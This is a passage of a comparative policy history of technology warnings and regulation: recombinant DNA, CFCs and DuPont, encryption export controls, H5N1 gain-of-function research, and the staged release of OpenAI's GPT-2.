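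A university laboratory that broke these rules could lose its grant, but the rules did not bind a company that spent its own money. Most of the later argument in Congress started from that gap.

### The Cambridge moratorium

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on gene splicing. Harvard University wanted to build a special laboratory for the work, and Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that an exposé in a local weekly helped prompt the hearing. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records Mayor Alfred Vellucci telling the university's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", since most people in the room were laypeople who did not understand it. On 7 July the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. It later extended the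 moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan (1976), rejected a panel of scientists because the scientists were the ones in dispute and he doubted that he could find any without fixed views. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He chose nine residents, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor. They were not all laypeople, as the city's health commissioner chaired the board and another member specialised in infectious diseases.

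After several months of study, the board recommended allowing P3 work under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a colleague who supported it, praised the board's work, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. On 7 February 1977 the council adopted the recommendations by nine votes to none. Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, also voted for them.

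The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. It set up a local committee to review every proposed experiment and required institutions to check, as far as they could, whether bacteria from the experiments were in their workers' intestines. It banned any experiment that the NIH considered too hazardous for a P3 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

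The biologists' own warning contributed much to this. Sullivan wrote that the issue had reached the council because scientists disagreed about the hazards. The council also used the NIH guidelines, which grew out of the 1974 letter, to decide which work to permit and which to forbid. But the warning was already two years old by the summer of 1976, and Cambridge would probably not have held a hearing without Harvard's new building plan. Still, few councillors would have known why they should fear a biology laboratory if the biologists had not issued their warning.

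### Why Congress did not pass a law

According to Time's 1977 article *Doomsday*, the Asilomar scientists increased public fear of gene splicing, although they thought they had eased it, because newspapers that had paid the subject little attention now printed alarming headlines. Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months after the conference. He complained that the scientists "were making public policy" in private, according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*. His 1975 bill to create a commission to study new developments in science did not pass the Senate.

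By 1977 he wanted much stronger regulation. *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* describes a national commission of eleven members, six of whom could not be biologists. The commission would license and inspect laboratories and could fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account in the libertarian magazine Reason. A House bill would also have extended federal rules to private laboratories.

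Scientists campaigned hard against the Senate bill, including some who had raised the original alarm. The journalist Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that a law was getting closer just as scientists became convinced that the work was safe. In the autumn Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) attributed this to the scientists' campaign. It also claimed that junior staff at Harvard risked their careers if they objected to senior colleagues' research. One associate professor, Ursula Goodenough, left the debate because she felt "very pressured". If she was typical, scientists appeared more united to Congress than they were.

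Harvard supported a federal law, provided that it overrode local ones such as Cambridge's, and its lobbyists drafted a version for the House. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* quotes a congressional aide who called the lobbyists' style "extraordinarily aggressive". Singer wanted the NIH guidelines to apply to all gene-splicing research, and in *Letter from Maxine Singer to Milton P. Gordon* she warned of the complications if each locality wrote its own rules. Environmental groups wanted to keep local powers. The local restrictions gave universities a reason to seek federal legislation, but the dispute over whether to override them made it harder to pass.

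Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House subcommittee on health, wrote the memorandum *The Recombinant DNA Act* to promote a simpler bill after the failures of 1977. In his view, nobody in Congress had disputed the safety standards, which would have been the NIH's in any case. He thought the bills failed because of amendments about procedure, and that many of the scientists who attacked them did not understand administrative law. His bill would have applied the containment rules to everyone for two years, with a civil penalty of $5,000. Fredrickson personally endorsed it, but it did not become law either.

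### Whether Asilomar kept the law away

Many people remember Asilomar as the meeting where scientists regulated themselves and so made legislation unnecessary. The National Library of Medicine gives a similar account, crediting the scientists' sense of professional obligation along with the NIH's power to withhold money.

Zimmerman's memorandum offers some support for the idea that the NIH guidelines forestalled legislation. Members of Congress who wanted safe laboratories could see that most researchers were already following a serious set of rules. A law would have added enforcement and covered private companies, but it would have changed little in a typical university laboratory.

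The timing fits less well with the idea that Asilomar satisfied Congress. Congressional interest grew after February 1975, and the strongest bills came two years later. Whatever stopped them probably happened in 1977.

That year the scientists lobbied, and the evidence about safety improved. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut infection. It is hard to say whether the lobbying or the evidence mattered more, because the new evidence was the lobbyists' main argument. The campaign might have failed without it, but senators might not have learned of it for years if the scientists hadn't lobbied.

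Luck may also have helped, as no laboratory accident injured anyone. In an embarrassing failure of self-regulation, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned an insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Senators questioned them in November 1977, but Congress still did not pass a bill. An outbreak of disease near a laboratory would have been a much harder test of self-regulation.

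British scientists also took part in the pause and in the Asilomar meeting, which the biologist Sydney Brenner helped organise. Yet Fredrickson notes that by 1990 the Health and Safety Executive and the environment ministry had statutory authority over the work in Britain, and that the European Community was preparing directives. The comparison is only partial, because Britain regulates laboratories differently in general and the effect of Asilomar can't be isolated, but it shows that the same scientists' restraint could be followed by legislation in another country.

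The most defensible claim is therefore that Asilomar produced a substitute for a law. Once new evidence had reduced the fear, Congress could leave the guidelines in place without legislating. Without that evidence, Congress might have written the same guidelines into law, as Cambridge did.

The scientists found their warning hard to take back. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, nearly four years after Asilomar, and the argument over gene splicing took up a third to a half of Fredrickson's working hours between 1976 and 1978 (National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*). Part of the difficulty was that scientists have an interest in continuing their own work, so their claim that the danger has passed deserves more scrutiny than their call for a pause, even if the later claim rests on better evidence.

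### A warning about someone else's product

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics, because the gases were cheap and not poisonous. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that almost all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere and break down there, releasing chlorine, which would attack the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

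The danger comes from chlorine's role as a catalyst, which means that it takes part in a reaction without being used up:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). It then passes the atom it took to a loose oxygen atom and can react with ozone again, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Less ozone would let more ultraviolet light through, which could cause skin cancers and damage crops.

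Molina and Rowland had no CFC business to give up, so officials could not judge their sincerity by what they sacrificed and had to judge the chemistry instead. The companies that knew most about CFCs had a strong interest in doubting that chemistry. DuPont, the largest, owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont and other companies put $3–5 million into academic research, while DuPont urged officials to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs added $8 billion a year to the economy and employed more than 200,000 Americans.

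DuPont also promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Unlike the biologists, who paused their work before studying the danger, DuPont kept selling and left itself room to dispute which research was credible. The promise required no immediate change, so it gave campaigners little reason to stop.

In 1975, legislators in a dozen states introduced bills on CFCs. Oregon banned them in spray cans, and New York required labels on cans that contained them. A federal task force recommended restrictions if a National Academy of Sciences study confirmed its assessment. Companies that bought CFCs moved faster. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that year that it would stop using them as propellants. Others followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The aerosol market for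 CFCs was therefore already shrinking when the federal government banned nonessential aerosol uses in 1978.

European governments rejected the American approach, and European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with too many factories, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. DuPont had learned that a purely national rule could hurt it while helping its competitors.

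### DuPont changes its mind

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend its controls beyond spray cans. DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance against the plan. Ronald Reagan's administration, which soon took office, had little enthusiasm for new regulation. The National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual loss of the ozone layer from 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes.

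In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. The "ozone hole" revived public interest at once, although researchers still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFC emissions. The company still denied any "immediate hazard", but argued that scientists could not determine what rate of growth would be safe and that limiting emissions while research continued would be prudent. It also said that companies could produce substitutes in volume within about five years with the right incentives.

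Maxwell and Briscoe argue that those incentives explain a good deal. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill or money to make them. Customers would never switch voluntarily at that price, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. A worldwide limit would also bind DuPont's European rivals, which the American ban of the 1970s had not done. Smaller producers, which could not compete in the new markets, would lose the most.

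Company officials gave a scientific explanation for DuPont's change of position. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence in light of rising production. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the sales lost in spray cans. They found that continued growth would significantly reduce the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested. This is a respectable reason to change position even without a new discovery about chlorine, because DuPont had earlier argued for waiting partly on the basis that world production was not growing.

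Profit alone cannot explain when DuPont came to support a treaty. CFCs were already a poor business in 1980, and DuPont had identified several possible substitutes by then, yet it fought the EPA's proposal. By 1986, production was rising, the ozone hole had alarmed the public, and the EPA was saying that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the director of the industry alliance thought that strict American rules were inevitable unless companies acted. Supporting a milder treaty was a way to avoid those rules.

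Commercial interest explains more about the kind of rule DuPont wanted. The company preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. DuPont also supported the treaty only if it was assured that European producers would gain no advantage. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to Greenpeace's critical case study *Du Pont*. Smith (1998) is more generous and credits the company with lobbying between 1986 and 1988 for a quick and stronger agreement. The two accounts may disagree partly because of the dates they cover, since DuPont's position hardened considerably in 1988.

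Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze CFC production at 1986 levels and then required cuts in consumption that would reach 50% by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Instruments on research aircraft were only then providing proof that chlorine caused the ozone hole. In March 1988 an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone had already fallen over the Northern Hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont decided to phase out CFCs. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during that week. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that managers had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and hardly needed to discuss it again.

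DuPont could not be sure of profiting from CFC substitutes, though it may still have expected to. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that one promising solvent turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions and no longer needed DuPont's product. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the replacements. The best explanation is that new evidence and the threat of American regulation led DuPont to accept a limit, and the prospect of selling substitutes made a worldwide limit attractive.

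### How far governments went

On the scale of government responses from 0 to 5, the outcomes look like this.

| Response | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, laboratories with NIH grants, 1976 | 4 | Some work needed approved containment before it could start |
| NIH guidelines, private companies, 1976 | 2 | Companies could choose whether to comply |
| Cambridge moratorium, 1976 | 2 in form, 5 in effect | The council relied on "good faith", and the riskier work stopped |
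| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | 4, with a ban on the riskiest work | A city committee reviewed every proposal |
| Congress on gene splicing, 1975–78 | 1 | It held hearings but passed no law |
| US ban on CFCs in most spray cans, 1978 | 5 | Companies had to withdraw a product from sale |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Closest to 5 | It required large cuts in a product already on sale, over more than a decade |

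CFCs were already in the air and production continued, so a government that believed Molina and Rowland had to take products off the market. Gene splicing had barely begun and nobody was selling it, so there was nothing to withdraw, but officials could make it safer by telling laboratories how to do it. Because of this difference, the higher ranking of the CFC measures does not show that resisting a warning brings harsher treatment than issuing one.

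This also limits how far the gene-splicing case applies to a product with millions of users. In 1974 a fairly small group of scientists wanted to splice genes, and most of them depended on the NIH for money. They could agree on a pause at a single meeting, and the NIH could enforce the rules afterwards. Nobody outside the laboratories lost a service. A company with paying customers loses revenue as soon as it pauses, and competitors that did not agree to pause can take those customers.

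CFCs reached millions of people, but few cared which gas was in their spray cans. They could buy a different can or a pump spray the next day, and Johnson Wax could change its propellant and keep its customers. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to switch, because their owners needed CFCs to service equipment worth billions of dollars. The industry mainly wanted to introduce substitutes as people bought new machines, so that the old ones did not become useless. The Montreal Protocol's timetable allowed this. Users of an online AI model may get no transition, because its developer can switch it off for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

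## Encryption and laboratory-made bird flu, 1991 to 2025

In the 1990s the American government required a licence to export encryption software, although its makers saw it as protection. In 2012 the Dutch government required an export licence for a scientific paper, after its lead researcher had called the virus it described "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Both governments were using export law to control information, and the courts did not finally settle in either case whether they could. The United States had dropped most of its encryption controls by 2000, but it made its rules on risky virus research much stricter between 2012 and 2026. The makers' statements about their own work explain only part of this difference.

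### Why US law treated encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, its main users were armies, diplomats and spies. The United States gained a great deal from reading other countries' messages, so officials had a reason to keep good American encryption away from foreigners. Encryption software was on the US Munitions List, the list of military goods that nobody may export without a licence, along with tanks and missiles.

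By 1991 banks, businesses and private computer users had their own reasons to want encryption. Researchers had published a method in the 1970s that made it much more practical. Each user has two mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the secret key will open it, so two people who have never met can write to each other privately.

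The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key. A key of *n* bits (ones and zeros) can take 2ⁿ values, and an attacker with no better method has to try them one by one. In the early 1990s exporters could fairly easily get permission for 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. A computer that could try all of these in an hour would need about seven and a half years for a 56-bit key and far longer than the age of the universe for a 128-bit key. In effect, the 40-bit limit let companies sell foreigners encryption that a well-equipped spy agency, or anyone else with enough computers, could break.

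### The investigation of Philip Zimmermann

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary users strong encryption. In June 1991 someone posted it to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program* (Weise, 1996) reported that federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. Exporting the program without a licence was a felony with a maximum sentence of 51 months, according to Arthur, then a science correspondent at The Independent.

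Zimmermann maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet himself (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). His lawyer said he had given it to friends as "a political statement" about the right to privacy, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. In January 1996 the prosecutors closed the investigation without charging anyone and would not say why. Speaking to the press, one of them warned people against "concluding the Internet is now free for export", according to McCullagh's mailing-list post *Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996).

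The prosecutors may have doubted they could win. Critics in the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* pointed out that anyone could legally ship the same code abroad on paper, and that the technology was already circulating worldwide. Simson Garfinkel, who had written a book about PGP, complained that the government had still not said whether posting software on the internet counted as exporting it.

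PGP's danger label came from the export law, not from Zimmermann, and it made good advertising. Weise told readers that the code was "so unbreakable" that the government classified it as munitions, and Arthur made the same connection. A danger label can therefore promote a product even when it comes from the product's opponents.

### A chip with a spare key

In April 1993 the administration of President Bill Clinton proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen when they had legal authority. The design worked as follows:

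1. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each stored half of it.
2. During a call, the chip sent a short block of data along with the scrambled speech. The block identified the chip and contained the key for that call, itself in encrypted form.
3. Police with authority for a wiretap could get both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the key for the call, and listen.

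The government conceded that Americans had a legitimate need for strong encryption when it offered the Clipper chip. But using the chip was voluntary, so a careful criminal could choose PGP instead. Few people bought telephones containing the chip, and foreign customers had little reason to buy one that the American government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the data block that gave police access.

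The administration moved on to "key recovery", under which approved organisations would keep spare keys. CDT's *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), a bulletin from a group that campaigned for online privacy, presented the new plan in its title as another version of Clipper.

### Moving the controls to Commerce

On 15 November 1996 Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). It moved certain encryption products from the Munitions List, which covers weapons, to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses (Encryption Compendium's *Executive Order 13026* (1996)). Exporters still needed licences. The new rules, which appeared in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December, imposed "new combined national security and foreign policy controls". If Congress passed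 a new export law that gave inadequate control over encryption, officials were to return it to the Munitions List (White House (1996)).

Companies could now export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. CDT objected that the export rules would continue to leave international communications vulnerable, because the dominant American manufacturers still had to design their products around them.

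The order also tried to preempt two arguments by declaring that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and that the government controlled encryption software because of what the software could do, regardless of any information it might contain. The second statement mattered because a young mathematician was suing the government over that point.

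Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, asked the government whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. The government replied that Snuffle was a munition and needed a licence in any form (Quimbee's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). Bernstein sued, arguing that source code, the text programmers write to create software, is speech. When the controls moved to the Commerce Department, he had to amend his complaint to include it. He won in the district court in 1997, but the court's order against the rules did not take effect while the government appealed (Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals finds that the Export Administration Regulations*).

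On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with him by two votes to one. It found that the rules "operate as a prepublication licensing scheme", which American courts rarely allow because it lets an official block speech before anyone has heard it. According to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), courts almost never reviewed export decisions unless someone claimed that the government had violated a constitutional right.

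Bernstein's victory never became binding, because the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its opinion. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the lower court (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein complained that the new rules were still too burdensome.

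Most exporters found the January 2000 encryption rules much easier to follow. Companies could now sell retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and programmers could publish open source code online if they notified the government.

### Why the encryption controls gave way

Once PGP was on computers abroad, no licensing rule could bring it back. That weakened the case for export controls, but it can't by itself explain why they ended, because PGP spread in 1991 and the controls lasted almost nine more years. Foreign supply mainly shifted the burden of the controls onto American companies, which lost sales because foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere.

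Those sales became more important as shopping and banking moved online. In 1996 the administration already acknowledged that legitimate use of encryption was widespread and that the market for it was valuable to the American economy. By the end of the decade, a web browser without strong encryption was poorly suited to business.

The litigation probably affected the timing of the relaxation, which the White House announced in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory. Officials may well have preferred to loosen the rules themselves rather than risk a binding defeat. But companies and members of Congress had been pressing for the change for years, so the ruling may only have hastened it.

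The people whom the controls left exposed also had a strong argument against them. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. It cost less than $250,000, which a criminal gang could have afforded. The government could no longer say that weak encryption abroad helped only American intelligence, since it also exposed companies and their customers to thieves. Officials accepted this for banks first, allowing exports of strong encryption to financial institutions in about 45 countries in 1998. Other businesses had to wait for the general relaxation. Businesses' need for protection probably did more than Bernstein's case to make the change last, because a later administration could have rewritten the rules again but could not have removed encryption from online commerce.

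The licensing system itself survived, and the Commerce Department used export controls again in June 2026, this time on an AI model.

### A researcher describes his own virus

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people. By late 2011, more than 500 people were known to have caught it, and over half of them had died. The true death rate may be lower, since doctors can miss mild cases. The virus did not spread easily from person to person. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could start to do so. Each group produced a version of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as humans do.

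In September 2011 Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta. According to the journal *Science*, he told the conference newspaper, "This is very bad news, indeed," and described the virus as spreading as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November he gave *Science* the line about the most dangerous viruses. Honigsbaum, writing in the Gulf Times, credits the line to a resourceful reporter who had seen a possible headline and sought Fouchier out. But a copy of the *Science* report on the blog Pandemic Information News (2011) describes Fouchier as "bracing for a media storm".

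Medical Xpress (2011) reported that he hoped his findings would prod countries where the virus was widespread, such as Indonesia and Egypt, to work harder at preventing a pandemic. But the governments that took action over his research were those of the United States and the Netherlands.

Early in 2012 Fouchier gave a biodefence meeting a milder account of the virus. Virology Blog pointed out that this directly contradicted his earlier statement that it spread as well as seasonal flu. He had a reason to play up the danger the previous September if he wanted health ministers to listen, and a reason to play it down by the time of the meeting, because a US advisory board had asked him to leave details out of his paper. An official would have needed his data to know which account to trust.

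### The American board changes its mind

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the American government on research that others could misuse. In October 2011 officials asked it to review the two groups' papers. Its chair, Paul Keim, told *Science* that he could not think of another pathogen "as scary as this one". In December the board, whose recommendations were not binding, advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out details that would help someone repeat the work.

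On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. They said they wanted to give governments and the public time to discuss the research, and they later extended the pause to about a year. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who had stopped some of their work before any official asked, the flu researchers stopped only after the government had objected, so their pause was weaker evidence that they feared the viruses themselves.

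At the end of March, after considering revised papers and new data, the board reversed itself and supported full publication of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. One difficulty with withholding details was that the government had not found a workable way to share them only with the scientists and health officials who needed them. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June. Supporters argued that publication would help protect people against future pandemics, according to Scientific American's *Deadly Pandemic Bird Flu Details Finally Are Made Public*.

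### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government intervened while the American board was still reconsidering. On 7 March 2012 the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that Fouchier needed an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012), published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. European rules covered such information because it might help someone make a biological weapon, but exempted basic scientific research. Fouchier thought his work qualified for the exemption.

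Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. "We are convinced we do not need one," he said in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. But he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April.

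Erasmus then went to court over the principle, but in September 2013 judges in Haarlem upheld the government's demand for a licence. Fouchier said he was "stunned" (DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013)). The ruling meant that similar Dutch studies would also need permits (CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*).

In the summer of 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without deciding who was right. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so the court saw no live dispute for the lower court to judge. Bernstein's appeal ended similarly, when the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Both researchers had won something in practice, but the courts left later researchers without a clear answer, and a cautious virologist in Rotterdam would probably still apply for a licence.

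### American rules from 2012 to 2026

On 29 March 2012, while the biosecurity board was meeting, the US government issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to check the projects they funded for such research, concentrating on 15 dangerous germs and toxins, and agree on ways to reduce the risks. A second policy, in September 2014, required universities and other institutions to screen their own research.

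On 17 October 2014 the government went further and stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful or better at spreading through the air among mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research, because it gives a germ an ability it did not have. The government also asked researchers to pause existing projects of this kind voluntarily. The announcement followed a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, none of which involved an experiment like Fouchier's. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have come into contact with live anthrax, the agency had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus.

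In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a framework for reviewing proposals before funding them. Officials later approved further work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. Evidently, a danger label doesn't have to stop a researcher permanently if the government has a procedure to review individual experiments.

The Covid-19 pandemic drew much wider attention to gain-of-function research. A 2024 policy combined the separate rules for dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens, and universities had prepared to follow it from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days (Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

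In his order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), President Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* attributes the order to Trump's belief that the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory leak. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about where the virus came from.

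The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. If researchers are unsure whether a project falls under the ban, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies can still fund purely computational research unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people.

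The head of the NIH called the policy the first explicit ban on such research (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The American Society for Microbiology objected that it was broad enough to impede work on infectious diseases and future outbreaks (ASM 2026). The new system was due to start in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It does not bind laboratories that take no federal money, much as the 1976 gene-splicing guidelines did not bind private companies. According to the policy, stopping those laboratories would take a new law.

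On the 0-to-5 scale of government responses, the encryption measures fall between 2 and 4, and the virus research measures range from 1 to nearly 5.

| Response | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption on the Munitions List, until 1996 | 4 | Exporters needed a licence, though domestic sales were free |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | 2 | Companies and customers could ignore it |
| Executive Order 13026, 1996 | 4 | Commerce took over the licensing |
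| Encryption rules of 2000 | 4 for retail products, 3 for open source code | Products needed one review; publishers of code only had to notify the government |
| US board's request on H5N1, 2011 | 1 in form, close to 4 in effect | The board could only advise, but the papers waited for its second opinion |
| Dutch licence, 2012 | 4 | Fouchier needed permission to publish |
| US policies of 2012 and 2014 | 3 | Agencies and universities had to screen research |
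| US funding pause, 2014 | Closest to 5 | New federal money stopped, but private work could continue |
| US framework, 2017 | 4 | Risky proposals needed review before funding |
| US policy of 2024 | 4 | It required review of risky work, but Trump ordered its replacement before it took effect |
| US order of 2025 and policy of 2026 | Closest to 5 | They ended or suspended federal support for whole categories of research |

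### How much the researchers' words mattered

The Dutch response is the easiest to connect with what Fouchier said. According to slides made available by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the American debate took the Dutch government by surprise, and the government saw an export licence as "the only instrument available". Fouchier's remarks had done much to start that debate, but Dutch officials used export law because it was available, not because of what he had said.

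The board would probably have acted on the papers alone, even without Fouchier's remarks. It began its review in October 2011, a month before his most famous remark. That December it made the same request of him and Kawaoka, who had done similar work but drawn much less public attention to it. The following March, six board members voted against Fouchier's paper and none against Kawaoka's. Fouchier's remarks may have lost him some support, but the two viruses also differed, and Kawaoka had reported that his did not kill the ferrets.

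The 2012 policy followed the dispute so closely that the two are hard to separate, but the dispute was about the experiments themselves as well as how people described them. Accidents explain the 2014 pause better than the dispute does. By 2025, Fouchier's comments were almost 14 years old, and the main influences on policy were the pandemic and a new president's quarrel with his predecessor.

*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), a virologist's essay in favour of the ban, still uses the experiments of Fouchier and Kawaoka to illustrate the newly prohibited work. It also notes that most of the policy's seven categories had appeared in a 2004 report, seven years before the Malta conference. Officials therefore already had a list of worrying experiments when the two groups gave them a well-known example.

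The virologists had far fewer allies than the encryption companies when the government tightened its rules. Few people used their viruses, no large industry sold them, and many laboratories depended on federal grants. Companies doing business online in 1999 knew that they needed strong encryption. Microbiologists can argue that the public will miss the research in the next outbreak, but the people it would help cannot yet know who they are.

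## AI warnings from GPT-2 to early 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a program called GPT-2 but withheld most of it. It cited biotechnology and computer security as fields with long-running debates about what was safe to publish. No government restricted GPT-2. Over the next seven years developers issued graver warnings about far more capable models, and the binding rules that followed mostly required them to produce documents and submit them to officials. Some of the harshest treatment of an AI company in those years was unrelated to any hazard found in its model.

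### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of writing from the internet. Given an opening sentence, it could produce several paragraphs in the same style, though often only after a few tries. On familiar subjects, about half the results were reasonable. The model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

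OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed several ways to misuse GPT-2, such as producing misleading news articles, impersonating people online and automating spam. OpenAI released a small version and withheld the full model, training code and data. The warning was tentative. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

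By May the experiment had become a staged release of four models with different numbers of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sets out the timetable.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper |
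| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on possible misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but nobody doing it, and most of those people seemed to understand little about the technology. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch, so the warning had apparently drawn the interest of some potential misusers.

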